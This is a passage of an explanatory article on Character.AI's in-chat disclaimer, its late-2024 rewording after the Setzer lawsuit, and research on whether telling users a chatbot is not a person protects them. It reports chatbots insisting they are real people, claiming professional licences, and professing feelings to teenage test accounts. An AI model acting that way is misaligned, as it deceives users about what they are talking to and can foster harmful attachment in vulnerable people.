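# Character.AI's In-Chat "Not a Real Person" Disclaimer and Its Revisions, 2022–2024

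## What did Character.AI's original notice tell users?

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people converse with chatbots that play roles, such as a video-game hero, a dead philosopher, a grammar teacher or a psychologist. Its developer, Character Technologies, calls each persona a Character. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. At Google they had helped create LaMDA, a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce plausible new text) designed for open-ended conversation. Google kept LaMDA from the public while it worked on safeguards.

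Character.AI opened to everyone as a test version on the web on 16 September 2022, the day the company announced it on Twitter, according to the internet-culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme. The mobile app followed on or about 23 May 2023, according to the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection suit against the company. By October 2024, more than 20 million people were using the service. That month, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described it as the market leader in companion chatbots, which people use for continuing social, emotional or romantic conversation.

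Users can make a Character without programming by filling in a web form. The fullest description of the form comes from the Setzer lawsuit, which Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), the creator enters a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting. The creator may also add a "definition", a longer text that usually holds sample dialogue for the model to imitate. The creator then makes the Character public, available to people with a link, or private.

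The greeting is the only message in the chat that the creator writes. The company's model, not a person, generates the replies by predicting what the persona would say next, given its definition and the conversation so far. Creators cannot read other people's chats with their Characters. Users can replace a reply with their own words, and an "edited" tag then appears beside it. Garcia alleges that the model's replies often don't follow the creator's specifications. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which took her allegations as true for an early ruling, likewise describes custom Characters as relying mainly on the company's programming and training data.

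### The line at the top of the chat

Character.AI's original notice was one sentence, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The earliest known dated record of it is in the Washington Post article *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* (Tiku, 2022), published on 7 October 2022, which reported that it appeared "at the top of every chat". The public test had opened three weeks earlier, and it is not known whether the company put up the notice on opening day or added it during those weeks.

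Later sightings show the same wording in the same place. A user's screenshot from January 2023, reproduced by Know Your Meme, shows the notice in the header of a chat with Mario, below the Character's name and the creator's handle. That July, Fortune (2023) found it "at the tops of screens" and said it was meant to keep users grounded in reality. The newsletter editor Ian Krietzberg, in *I downloaded Character AI. It’s profoundly disturbing*, reported seeing it in red between the Character's name and the text of the chat in late October 2024, a week after Garcia sued. This suggests the sentence was in use for at least two years, though the sightings are months apart.

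The screen had other labels besides the notice. Tiku also described an "AI" button beside each Character's handle, and another of the January 2023 screenshots has a small "c.AI" tag next to the name of a Harry Potter Character.

### Invented, not human, not licensed

A notice on a chatbot can tell users at least three things: that the content is invented, that the speaker is not human, and that the speaker holds no professional licence. All three were true on Character.AI, so it is easy to treat them as one message, but they don't always occur together. A novelist invents content but is human, a station announcement may come from a machine and still be accurate, and a friend who gives advice about grief is human and sincere but has no licence.

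The original notice told users only that the content was "made up", not what produced it. The one noun that might have described the source, "Characters", is the company's own term, and in ordinary English a character is a role that a human actor can play. Readers could still infer that the speaker was software, as most adults presumably did, because "AI" appeared in the service's name, on the button and in the tag. But the header of the Mario chat also showed, just above the notice, the handle of the user who had created the Character. Someone who did not know how the service worked might well have supposed that this person was typing.

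The lack of a licence was even harder to infer from the notice. Quartz's list of Characters available in 2023 included a psychologist who could provide support and an English teacher who would help with grammar. Garcia alleges that Characters posing as mental health professionals were among the most popular and most heavily featured. To reach the right conclusion from the notice, a user had to reason that the psychologist's qualifications were something a Character said, that they were therefore made up, and that the advice deserved no professional trust. This reasoning works tolerably well if the Character claims a licence in conversation, but less well if "psychologist" is just the Character's name, because the name appears at the top of the screen and is not something the Character says.

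The word "everything" in the notice was not quite true. Tiku got good book recommendations from a Character called Librarian Linda. De Freitas encouraged his mother to practise her English on the service, and both founders cited a user who said a chatbot had helped with some emotional struggles. None of these uses makes sense if every word is made up. A user who has found several replies accurate has reason to take the notice loosely, and must then decide alone which replies it covers. Deciding wrongly does little harm when the Character is a grammar teacher, but may do more when it is a psychologist.

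The wording most likely reflects a worry about impersonation, though this is a guess about motive. Tiku mentions the notice directly after quoting a Donald Trump Character on possible voter fraud, and Fortune mentions it in a passage on parody and requests to take down avatar images. Techopedia's *Character.AI*, a product explainer, repeats an argument that the notice marks the celebrity Characters as parody, which the US Constitution protects. "Made up" is the right warning for a reader who might believe that Trump or Elon Musk had really said something, but it does little to help a user who wonders whether anybody is on the other end.

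### A Character that says it is human

Suppose a user has chatted for an hour with a Character playing a detective and sincerely asks whether it is a real person. The Character replies, "Yes, of course," and the user looks up at the notice.

Under the notice, the detective's yes is made up because a Character said it. "Made up" should be read here as "invented without regard to truth" rather than "false". If it meant "false", users could conclude from the yes that no real person was there. But if the detective had truthfully said it was only an AI, they would have to conclude that they were talking to a human. The notice therefore only removes the reply's value as evidence, and users know no more about whether somebody is typing than they did before they asked.

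The user may also suspect that a staff member or the Character's creator has taken over the chat. If so, the messages are no longer the Character's, and a sentence about what Characters say does not apply to them.

Krietzberg ran something close to this test in a long conversation with a Character called Detective Haywire. The chatbot never indicated that it was a chatbot, even when Krietzberg pressed it. It did volunteer that it was "not a therapist", and described itself as "just someone trying to listen". Strictly, the notice applied equally to the true statement about therapy and the misleading "someone". Krietzberg found the notice very easy to ignore.

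One conversation doesn't show how often this happened. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, also warned that Characters may claim to be "real" despite disclaimers, though its assessment dates from April 2025, after the company had announced the revised notice. Garcia alleges, without giving a count, that "many if not most" Characters insist on being real when users ask.

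### The design around the notice

Garcia cites that insistence as one of several examples of anthropomorphic design, meaning design choices that make software seem human. She alleges that the chat window copies the look of an ordinary messaging app. Three dots appear before a reply, as if a person were typing, although the model does not type or pause over its words. Characters stutter to convey nerves and use sounds such as "Uhm", "Mmmmmm" and "Heh". They may return to a subject that the user has tried to leave. The company also began giving Characters voices in late 2023, at first for paying subscribers, and added two-way calls in June 2024.

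These are allegations, which the court has accepted only for the purpose of deciding whether the case could proceed. Some are stronger than others. Krietzberg saw the typing dots independently. But the complaint also lists the ability to understand misspelled messages, which is hardly a trick, since any modern language model can do it. Hesitation sounds could come from the model's training text or a creator's sample dialogue as easily as from a decision to deceive. The charge that the company "programs" Characters to identify as real people may also be overstated. A model that predicts what a detective would say when asked if he is human will tend to answer "yes" unless its makers train it to do otherwise. It is still fair to ask why the company left that tendency in place. Garcia argues that nothing required such a human-like design and that the company chose it because it was more lucrative.

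The source of the cues makes little difference to someone reading the notice. They all suggest that a person is there, and they appear with the replies, where the user is already looking. The notice stays at the top of the screen and is about whether the words are true. It does not contradict the cues, so a user can accept that the story is invented and still feel that somebody is telling it.

The founders knew about this pull. As Tiku noted at the launch, the Google paper on LaMDA, which both founders co-wrote, warned that people "anthropomorphize and extend social expectations to nonhuman agents" even when they know they are dealing with an AI. The warning is awkward for the company, but it also casts doubt on whether a blunter notice would have solved the problem, since the people it describes already knew they were not talking to a person.

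The company addressed the doubt directly on a help page, which said that "Characters are good at pretending to be real" and explained that this meant imitating how humans talk. The Commonwealth of Kentucky quotes the sentence as a marketing promise. But the page's title, which survives in the web address the state cites, suggests that the page was written for users whose Character had started to talk like a real person behind the keyboard, and who wanted to know whether people were watching their chats. The sentence would reassure those users that the Character was pretending.

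The company's help page told users who were uneasy enough to look for it that the speaker was not human. Companies tend to write help pages for questions that users keep asking, so this page is fair evidence that the labels on the chat screen left some people unsure, though it doesn't show how many. It is unclear when the company wrote the page, which the state's lawyers consulted in November 2025.

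### Why the notice stood outside the conversation

A good reason not to have the Character itself make the disclosure is that much of what people do on Character.AI is role-play, which fails if one player keeps breaking character. The Welsh government's guide for families, Hwb's *Character.AI*, lists staying in character among the service's basic features. Some of the most popular early Characters ran text adventures, including one that Tiku found in which the narrator was the AI controlling a spaceship. In such a story, "are you human?" may be part of the plot. Shazeer gave the more serious example of a trainee hostage negotiator who wants a chatbot that acts like a terrorist. A sincere question and one asked within the game can use the same words, and with a fixed line above the dialogue, the software doesn't have to tell them apart.

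De Freitas compared the notice to the disclaimer on a film based on real events. The audience knows the film is entertainment, expects some departure from the truth, and can enjoy it without being "too afraid" of the downsides. This is a sound defence of the phrase "made up", but filmgoers already know that the characters can't hear them, whereas a chatbot replies to its users and can address them by name.

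Many users may not have needed the notice. Tom Roberts, whose research the University of Exeter summarises in *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, argues that people make-believe that AI characters are trusted, likeable companions while knowing that little is morally at stake in the exchange. For such users, the original notice was enough. Roberts also warns that chatbots can discuss the day's news and present themselves as having opinions of their own, which a character in a novel cannot do with the reader. These abilities make it harder for users to keep treating the exchange as fiction.

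The role-play argument justifies the notice's placement but not its wording, because a plain statement that the user was talking to a computer program would have fitted in the same place and left the detective in role. The company adopted wording of that kind when it revised the notice in late 2024, and added a warning about professional advice for Characters who pose as therapists or doctors.

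## How did the wording change in late 2024?

Character.AI gave the New York Times the text of a new notice in October 2024, as the Setzer lawsuit became public. It appeared on users' screens some weeks later, by 10 December at the latest. The new notice was 28 words long, four times the length of the original, and added that the chatbot was not a person.

### From the lawsuit to the screen

Megan Garcia sued in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida on Tuesday 22 October, according to Law360's docket listing, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2024). The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, dated the filing to Wednesday, when the news broke. Garcia's complaint named Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as defendants. The claims included wrongful death, negligence and violations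 of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). Garcia also asked for an injunction, a court order requiring the defendants to change their conduct.

Roose had already read a draft of the complaint and interviewed Garcia for a New York Times column, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, dated 23 October. When he asked the company for comment, a spokeswoman, Chelsea Harrison, said it would "imminently" add safety features aimed at younger users, including a notification after an hour on the app and a revised warning message. Harrison supplied the full text of the warning: "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person ..."

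The company also published a blog post about safety, which was online by 05:30 on 23 October, according to the time stamp on a Blockchain.News summary. Later that day the company linked to the post from a message of condolence on X, although TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* pointed out that the post itself did not mention the death. In *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen's death*, written for the technology news site The Verge, Roth (2024) listed the promised changes, including a revised disclaimer on every chat. These reports give the disclaimer's purpose but not its wording, so Roose's column is the earliest known source for the text.

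Krietzberg still saw the original wording about a week after Garcia sued, so the notice had not changed for everyone by then. TechRadar had written that the company "has rolled out" its new measures, which could suggest that the notice changed in October.

The company repeated its pledge in a second blog post, "The Next Chapter", which set out a roadmap for the service. Wang (2024), in *Character.AI Unveils Future Roadmap*, summarised the post on 14 November. Dupré, in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, written the day after the post, called it the company's second safety update in less than a month and noted that it gave no firm timeline. The post therefore most likely dates from 14 November or very shortly before. Three weeks after Harrison called the changes imminent, the company still described the revised disclaimer as a future change.

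The first dated report of the new wording is from 10 December. In *Lawsuit*, a story about a new suit by two Texas families carried by Michigan Public, NPR's Bobby Allyn mentioned that users who started a chat could see a disclaimer under the dialogue box. Allyn quoted the new text, with a small difference in the first sentence.

On 12 December the company announced safety measures for teenagers, including a separate model for users under 18, parental controls due in early 2025 and a replacement for the original notice. According to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, the new text was on every bot when the reporter visited the site. It matched, word for word, what Harrison had sent to Roose seven weeks earlier, so rewriting did not cause the delay.

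### Narrowing down the date

The wording therefore changed in the roughly six weeks between Krietzberg's sighting in late October and Allyn's on 10 December. The change probably came in the second half of that period, because Character.AI listed the new notice among coming improvements in mid-November and would have had little reason to do so if it were already in place. Different users may have received the new text at different times. The Verge described the old disclaimer as "being replaced" the same day its reporter found the new one everywhere.

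The company's announcements are weaker evidence here than what users saw on their screens. In its October post, the company said it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when they used certain terms. Dupré found in tests that the pop-up rarely appeared, and little had changed weeks later.

*Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026), an academic study of how the service's users talk about it on Reddit, gives a broader date for the change. Bell recorded the original notice during fieldwork between June and August 2024 and added in a footnote that the wording changed in late 2024.

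The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated web page copies, does not help date the change more precisely. Bell cites its copies of the old site's home page and FAQ, but the notice appeared inside chats, and no archived chat page from these months is known to show either wording.

### Why the company acted when it did

The company probably would not have announced the changes that day without the lawsuit and a reporter's questions. According to Roose, Harrison described the new features after the request for comment. The blog post was online within about a day of the filing, and the company connected the two by attaching the post to its condolences.

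The decision to rewrite the notice may be older. Harrison told Roth that the company's trust and safety team had introduced numerous measures over the previous six months. Harrison also had the new text ready to send, which suggests that somebody wrote it before Roose got in touch, though a 28-word notice could have been written quickly afterward. Even if the draft was earlier, the lawsuit could still have prompted it, because Garcia gave interviews before the filing as part of a planned media tour, and the company may well have known that the suit was coming.

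The Texas suit can't explain the wording of the notice, which dates from October. The December announcement could suggest a similar link because the families' complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), has a filing date of 9 December, and the headline of Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) put the two events together. But TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens* mentions that its reporter had discussed the new tools with the company before details of the Texas case emerged. The suit may still have affected how the company presented the measures.

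### What each clause added

The table sets the two notices beside the professional warning, which The Verge found on a Character called "Therapist".

| | Original notice | Revised notice | Professional warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker is | Not covered | "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person." | "this is not a real person or licensed professional." |
| Whether to believe it | "Everything Characters say is made up!" | "Treat everything it says as fiction." | Not covered |
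| Whether to act on it | Not covered | "What is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice." | "Nothing said here is a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis, or treatment." |

The first clause closes the largest gap in the original notice. When a detective Character claims to be a real person, a user who reads the revised notice learns that the claim is false, whereas the original only gave the user reason not to trust it. The new clause also addresses the suspicion that a Character's creator or a staff member has taken over the chat, because it states what the user is talking to.

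In the summer of 2024, Bell came across Reddit posts, some possibly older, in which users worried that they had been talking to a real person. Other users answered with some impatience, and one pointed out that the notice was "right below the character name". That user took "made up" to mean "not human", an easy reading for someone who already knows the answer. The company's help pages covered the question by 7 August 2024, when Bell last consulted them, months before the company put an answer in the chat.

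Users could still misread "not a real person." On a Character modelled on Elon Musk, it could mean only that this is not the real Musk, though "A.I. chatbot" makes that reading less likely. The phrase also doesn't rule out feelings, so a Character could admit to being an AI and then declare its love for the user without contradicting the phrase.

The second clause does cover the declaration of love, since it tells the user to treat everything the chatbot says as fiction. The company replaced a statement that was false because it said "everything" with an instruction, which can't be false. Users who follow the instruction will treat accurate and inaccurate replies with the same caution. The company also dropped "Remember", which implied that the user already knew.

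The word "fiction" fits the way the company had begun to describe itself. Its acting chief executive, Dominic Perella, told TechCrunch that it was building an entertainment platform and wasn't trying to connect people with AI companions. But he also defended some personal conversations, such as rehearsing a difficult talk with a parent or discussing coming out. A user having such a conversation hopes to use something from it in real life, so they can't treat all of it as fiction. The instruction also covers only the chatbot's replies, not what users say about their own lives, such as real trouble at home.

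The original wording was weakest on advice, which the third clause of the revised notice addresses. "Talk to your mother tonight" reports nothing, so it makes little sense to call it true or made up. A user could accept that the speaker was invented and still think the suggestion was good. The new clause is a warning not to rely on advice about any subject, so it applies to characters who play friends and lovers as well as therapists.

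This last sentence reads as though a lawyer helped write it. ConductAtlas' *AI content treated as fiction disclaimer* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' policies, classes the text with a type of clause the service has found on 292 of 352 platforms. The sentence doesn't specify who should avoid relying on what. The minimum age for American users was 13 at the time, and most 13-year-olds don't say "relied upon."

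The three clauses cover what the chatbot is and how far to trust it, but none mentions attachment. A user can follow all three and still talk to the chatbot for hours. The hourly notification was the only part of the October package aimed at long sessions.

The sources differ slightly on the opening words. Roose and The Verge give "This is an A.I. chatbot", and Bell gives the same words with a full stop missing, but Allyn has "This is an AI". House style could explain the full stops in "A.I.", but not the missing "chatbot". Allyn may have seen a different version during the roll-out or copied the line inexactly. The longer form is better supported, since ConductAtlas later captured it from the company's site, and The Verge, which normally writes "AI", kept the full stops when quoting the screen. The difference hardly affects the meaning, although "chatbot" is probably plainer to a child.

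The notice may also have moved. Krietzberg and the Reddit user saw the original near the Character's name at the top of the chat, while Allyn saw the revised one under the dialogue box, close to where the user types. But Bell places the original at the bottom of every interaction, so the position may have varied between versions of the site. TechRadar wrote in October that the company wanted to make the disclaimer impossible to ignore, but in December The Verge's reporter described the revised notice as "a small note".

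### The warning on "Therapist"

The professional warning was harder to miss. When The Verge's reporter opened "Therapist", a yellow box with a warning symbol appeared in addition to the ordinary notice. The box directly contradicted the Character's tagline, "I’m a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common form of talking treatment).

The Verge reported that the box appears on bots whose descriptions include terms like "therapist" or "doctor", and TechCrunch added "psychologist" and similar professions. Neither gave a complete list. If the software checks only what the creator has written about the Character for such words, it will miss a Character that first claims a licence halfway through a conversation. It could also miss one that offers support without naming a profession. Roth mentions a mental health Character called "Are You Feeling Lonely", which Setzer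 had used and whose name contains no job title. In November, Dupré found profiles that claimed "expertise" in "crisis intervention", which a list of professions might not catch either.

"Therapist" kept its name, tagline and place on the site after Character.AI added the warning, so users saw a claim that the Character was licensed and a warning that it was not on the same screen. A user had presumably written the claim and the company had written the warning, but the company was displaying both. Neither The Verge nor TechCrunch reported any matching change to what such Characters say in conversation.

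The company could have gone further. According to TechRadar, it was already using blocklists to find and remove Characters that broke its rules, and Dupré noticed that it seemed to have cracked down on the word "suicide" in profiles. It could presumably have searched for "licensed" too. There is a case for keeping therapist Characters, since users may want to write a scene in a consulting room or practise for a first appointment, but neither use requires a tagline claiming a qualification.

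The box's wording on advice is also weaker than the ordinary notice, which rules out relying on any advice. Advice that is no "substitute" for a professional's may still be useful alongside it, or while the user waits for an appointment. Users of "Therapist" therefore got a larger box but a milder instruction, on the kind of Character whose advice they were most likely to want.

Complaints about chatbots using professional titles continued more than a year later. In January 2026, the Commonwealth of Kentucky alleged that chatbots calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors were giving minors mental health advice. The same month, Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a report on companion chatbots in general, warned that they may falsely claim professional qualifications.

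### The notice in 2025 and 2026

The company told the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy that it had added "prominent disclaimers", according to the Centre's podcast page *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, published on 14 January 2025. It described them in words close to those of the revised notice, including the phrase "fact or advice".

ConductAtlas captured the exact wording of the revised notice again on the company's site on 7 May 2026 and last recorded it on 10 July. It files the text under the terms of service, but this is probably the on-screen notice, because ConductAtlas' captures seem to include text from the surrounding interface. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026) lists changes to the same "terms" on 15 July that included labels for a summer-themed chat feature, which has its own reminder that the replies are fictional. ConductAtlas' *AI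 outputs are fiction disclaimer* records a similar line under the privacy policy. The revised notice thus appears to have kept its wording for at least a year and a half, although there is no capture of the full text from 2025.

In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 as of 24 November. After the change, the notice, which Harrison had first described among features for younger users, mainly reached people who had said they were adults. Kentucky alleges that children can still get into open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth.

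## Does telling users a chatbot is not a person protect them?

Companion chatbots can harm users whether or not they know they are talking to software. A user who believes a human is typing may trust, or fall in love with, somebody who doesn't exist. Another may know that software writes every reply and still become so attached that school, sleep and friendships suffer. The revised notice directly corrects the first user's mistaken belief. It helps the second user only if remembering that the chatbot is not a person weakens the attachment.

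"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications," which Character.AI's founders co-wrote, warned that people treat chatbots socially even when they know they are not talking to a person. This gave reason to doubt that a disclaimer would protect users.

### What did Setzer believe?

Accounts differ on whether Setzer understood that the Character was not real. Roose wrote that Setzer knew it was not a real person and that no human was typing its replies, and that the original notice was above all their chats if he ever forgot. He became attached anyway. Garcia's complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), opens by alleging that AI developers give their systems human qualities to "obfuscate between fiction and reality". In paragraph 173, she alleges that her son lacked the maturity to understand that the Character was not real.

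Neither account is strong evidence of what Setzer believed at 14. Roose drew on an interview with Garcia, court filings, chat logs and parts of Setzer's journal, but did not specify which of these supported his sentence about what Setzer knew. In the journal entry included in the column, Setzer describes loving the Character and feeling connected to it, which fits either account. The complaint presents one side of a lawsuit, and that side's case is stronger if a child could not understand the product.

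Both could also be right. "Not a real person" describes who is typing, but "not real" can also describe the affection and the promises. A teenager could know that software wrote the messages without grasping that nobody on the other end missed him between chats. He could also have understood this clearly in the morning and less clearly after several hours of role-play at night.

On Roose's account, Setzer already knew what the revised notice would have told him. It could have helped only by reminding him when he lost sight of that fact, and the original notice already served a similar purpose. On Garcia's account, a plainer notice could have helped more, because "made up" did not rule out a human author. But she alleges that Setzer lacked maturity as well as information, and a child who could not understand that the Character was unreal might not have learned it from one line of text. Her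 account is a better argument for keeping children off the service, or for making Characters less human, than for rewording the notice.

### How many users are mistaken?

Most people who talk to a chatbot seem to know what it is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Before the chat, one group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, another saw a disclosure that it was meant to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. When asked afterwards whom they had talked with, 98% of the control group chose "AI chatbot", compared with 99% of each of the other groups. The difference, about five people per group, could easily be chance.

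Almost 30% of the control group reported having seen an AI label, although they were shown none. A company that asked its users whether they had noticed its disclaimer would therefore get an inflated count.

The share of mistaken users may be higher on Character.AI, where a Character can insist that it is human. Bell's Reddit users worried that a person was answering them, so the confusion does occur. If 2% of the 20 million people using Character.AI in October 2024 had been wrong or unsure, that would have been 400,000 people. This figure is only an illustration, since the experiment did not sample the service's users, but on a service this large a notice can be worth having even if nearly everyone already knows what it says.

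Disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. Unlike the AI label, it probably told participants something they didn't already know. A companion service might likewise achieve more by telling users something new, for example that Characters tend to agree with them or that the company benefits when they keep coming back. There is no known published test of such a notice on a companion chatbot.

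### Does knowing weaken attachment?

The clearest test of a label's effect on closeness is a German study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In it, 334 university students swapped answers to eight personal questions with an unseen partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, some written by people and some by a language model. They told participants at random that the partner was a human or an AI, regardless of which it was. Participants then rated their closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

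Participants' average closeness rating was 3.72 when their partner was labeled an AI and 4.17 when their partner was labeled human. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the label accounted for roughly 1.5% of the variation in closeness (a partial eta squared of 0.015). Participants who believed they were talking to an AI still grew closer to it over the 15-minute exchange, with ratings rising by about 1.03 points, compared with 1.21 points for those who believed their partner was human.

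The revised notice may have an even smaller effect, because Kleinert and colleagues compared the AI label with a claim that the partner was human. Character.AI's original notice made no such claim, so the 2024 rewording gave most users much less new information than the label gave participants. The experiment also left out the users who cause most concern. It excluded people with mental health difficulties, and no participant talked to the same partner every day for months.

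An experiment with younger participants found a much larger difference. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 in the United States. Each participant read two short conversations in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. The first chatbot was warm, wrote in the first person and promised to be there, while the second was polite and informative and stated that AI doesn't experience feelings. The children rated their emotional closeness to the first at 3.62 out of 5 and to the second at 2.83, a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.25). They also found the second less human-like and trusted it slightly less, but their ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly.

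The two conversations differed mostly in tone, and only one line of the second mentioned that AI has no feelings. The warm chatbot wrote "I care" and "I've got your back", while the other reported what "many students" feel. A notice above the warm conversation would have left those phrases in place, so the experiment is better evidence for changing how a chatbot talks than for adding a notice. The children were also reading somebody else's chat, and a single rating afterwards can't show whether they would have become attached.

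In the same study, 67% of the children who expressed a preference or liked both styles equally chose the warm style and 14% chose the openly non-human one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. Children who preferred the warm style had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the non-human one, by roughly half a standard deviation or slightly more. Kim and colleagues did not follow what the children did next, but those with the most reason to use a less intimate chatbot might well leave it for a warmer competitor.

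Disclosures within the conversation may also make a chatbot seem less human. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of anthropomorphism in relationships with AI, found that replies in which a chatbot gave a disclaimer or described itself as an AI were associated with lower ratings for human-likeness (a coefficient of −0.15), likability (−0.08) and affective trust, or trust based on feeling (−0.06). The effects are modest, and they come from statements in the chatbot's replies, whereas Character.AI's notice appears outside them. The drop in likability also gives a company a commercial reason to leave such statements out of its characters' replies, in addition to the creative reason that they interrupt role-play.

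None of these experiments used Character.AI's wording. No known trial has given users of companion chatbots repeated reminders over weeks and then measured their attachment. The evidence supports a small effect on closeness to a new acquaintance but does not show what happens in a long relationship.

### A notice beside a Character that claims to be human

Users can also stop seeing a notice that never changes. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), prepared with Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic of Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, reports that the revised notice appeared at the bottom of every chat and that the testers soon stopped noticing it. The screen displayed only the first two clauses. Users had to click a small arrow to see the clause about not relying on the chatbot for fact or advice, and the testers didn't discover the arrow until they were writing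 the assessment. Because the testers were looking for risks, an ordinary user would probably do no better.

Hiding the warning about advice is a serious weakness. Like Allyn's, the testers' copy of the visible text lacks the word "chatbot", so some users probably saw a shorter version than the one the company gave Roose.

The testers posed as users of several ages, from teenagers to adults. On every account, Characters claimed more than once to be real, to have feelings or to do things that humans do. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old confessed to a crush, the Character answered that unexpected feelings "make us… human". Another told a 14-year-old's account that it often dreamed about the user. Common Sense Media also recorded that Characters clearly stated many times that they were not human. It did not publish the number of accounts or the share of conversations with false claims, and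 its testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The assessment shows that contradictions were easy to find, but not how often a typical user encountered one.

When a Character claimed to be a real person, the user had to decide which of two messages from the same company to believe. The notice was short, impersonal and identical in every chat, while the Character was answering the user's own question in the voice of somebody the user liked. It seems unlikely that users usually believed the notice, although no known experiment has compared the two.

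*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of 2,400 people in several countries, varied how human a chatbot's design and conversation were. Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the least human-like one, but not significantly higher for consciousness. People can therefore respond to a chatbot as more human without changing their beliefs about what it is, and a notice that corrects only those beliefs does not address that response.

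In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025), legal researchers Frei and Sparzynski cite the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with empathy although they knew it was a machine. They argue that disclosures should explain that a companion has no consciousness, cannot feel emotions and cannot return a user's affection. They would also require chatbots to answer truthfully when users ask what they are.

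If characters answered truthfully when asked whether they were real, they would no longer contradict the notice. But the chatbot would then have to distinguish a sincere question from a line in a story, a problem the fixed notice avoided. Character.AI could have accepted that this would spoil some scenes, at least for teenagers, whose accounts it already treated differently from December 2024.

### Could reminders do harm?

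Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that frequent reminders could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. Studies have repeatedly found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companions are not human. Knowing this may even strengthen the attachment, because people confide in a chatbot that they expect not to judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

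Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also expect reminders to hurt. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are saddened that it isn't human. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone if only the chatbot makes them feel supported. The researchers suggest that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases. In an interview with WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, Laestadius added that reminders might encourage intimate disclosures without the legal protection that a conversation with a doctor or lawyer has.

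The claim that knowledge does not prevent attachment has good support. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the case of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot cooler and more distant, the user grieved despite knowing that it was not human. This also fits the warning about distress, though one case can't separate the effect of distancing statements from that of losing a familiar personality.

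The evidence that reminders increase confiding is weaker. If users already know they are talking to software, a reminder gives them no new reason to open up. Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI, which is evidence against this effect, at least for a first meeting. The suggestion about suicidal thoughts is not based on any experiment. It is a reason to design reminders cautiously, but it does not show that they are dangerous.

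The argument also assumes that users deliberately seek out a chatbot for company, but many do not. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a Stanford study, only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. A notice at the start might reach such users before they become attached. Isolated users do seem to need particular care. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, though unhappier people may also be more likely to seek it.

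Other researchers want more reminders. In Undark (2025), researchers from the institute Data & Society accepted that most people know chatbots are not human, but still called for frequent reminders during conversations instead of one-time disclosures. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* proposes adding information about mental health risks and the signs of dependence. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) also recommends that chatbots regularly tell users they are not human. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which found that chatbots mirror users' emotions, lists reminders that chatbots are artificial among the crucial guardrails. None of these recommendations comes with a trial showing that reminders reduce dependence.

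The sharpest disagreement is over when reminders should appear. Data & Society wants disclosures during emotional exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders do the most harm when a lonely user is looking for support, and want research on when to pause them. Researchers could settle much of this by randomly varying when reminders appear and tracking users' loneliness and dependence.

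The objection mostly does not apply to Character.AI's notice, because the notice does not interrupt the conversation. A user in distress can overlook a line at the edge of the screen, as the Common Sense Media testers did. The notice is therefore unlikely to hurt an isolated user and equally unlikely to weaken the user's attachment to a chatbot. The objection applies more to the pop-up reminders that some lawmakers have since required.

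### The case for keeping the notice

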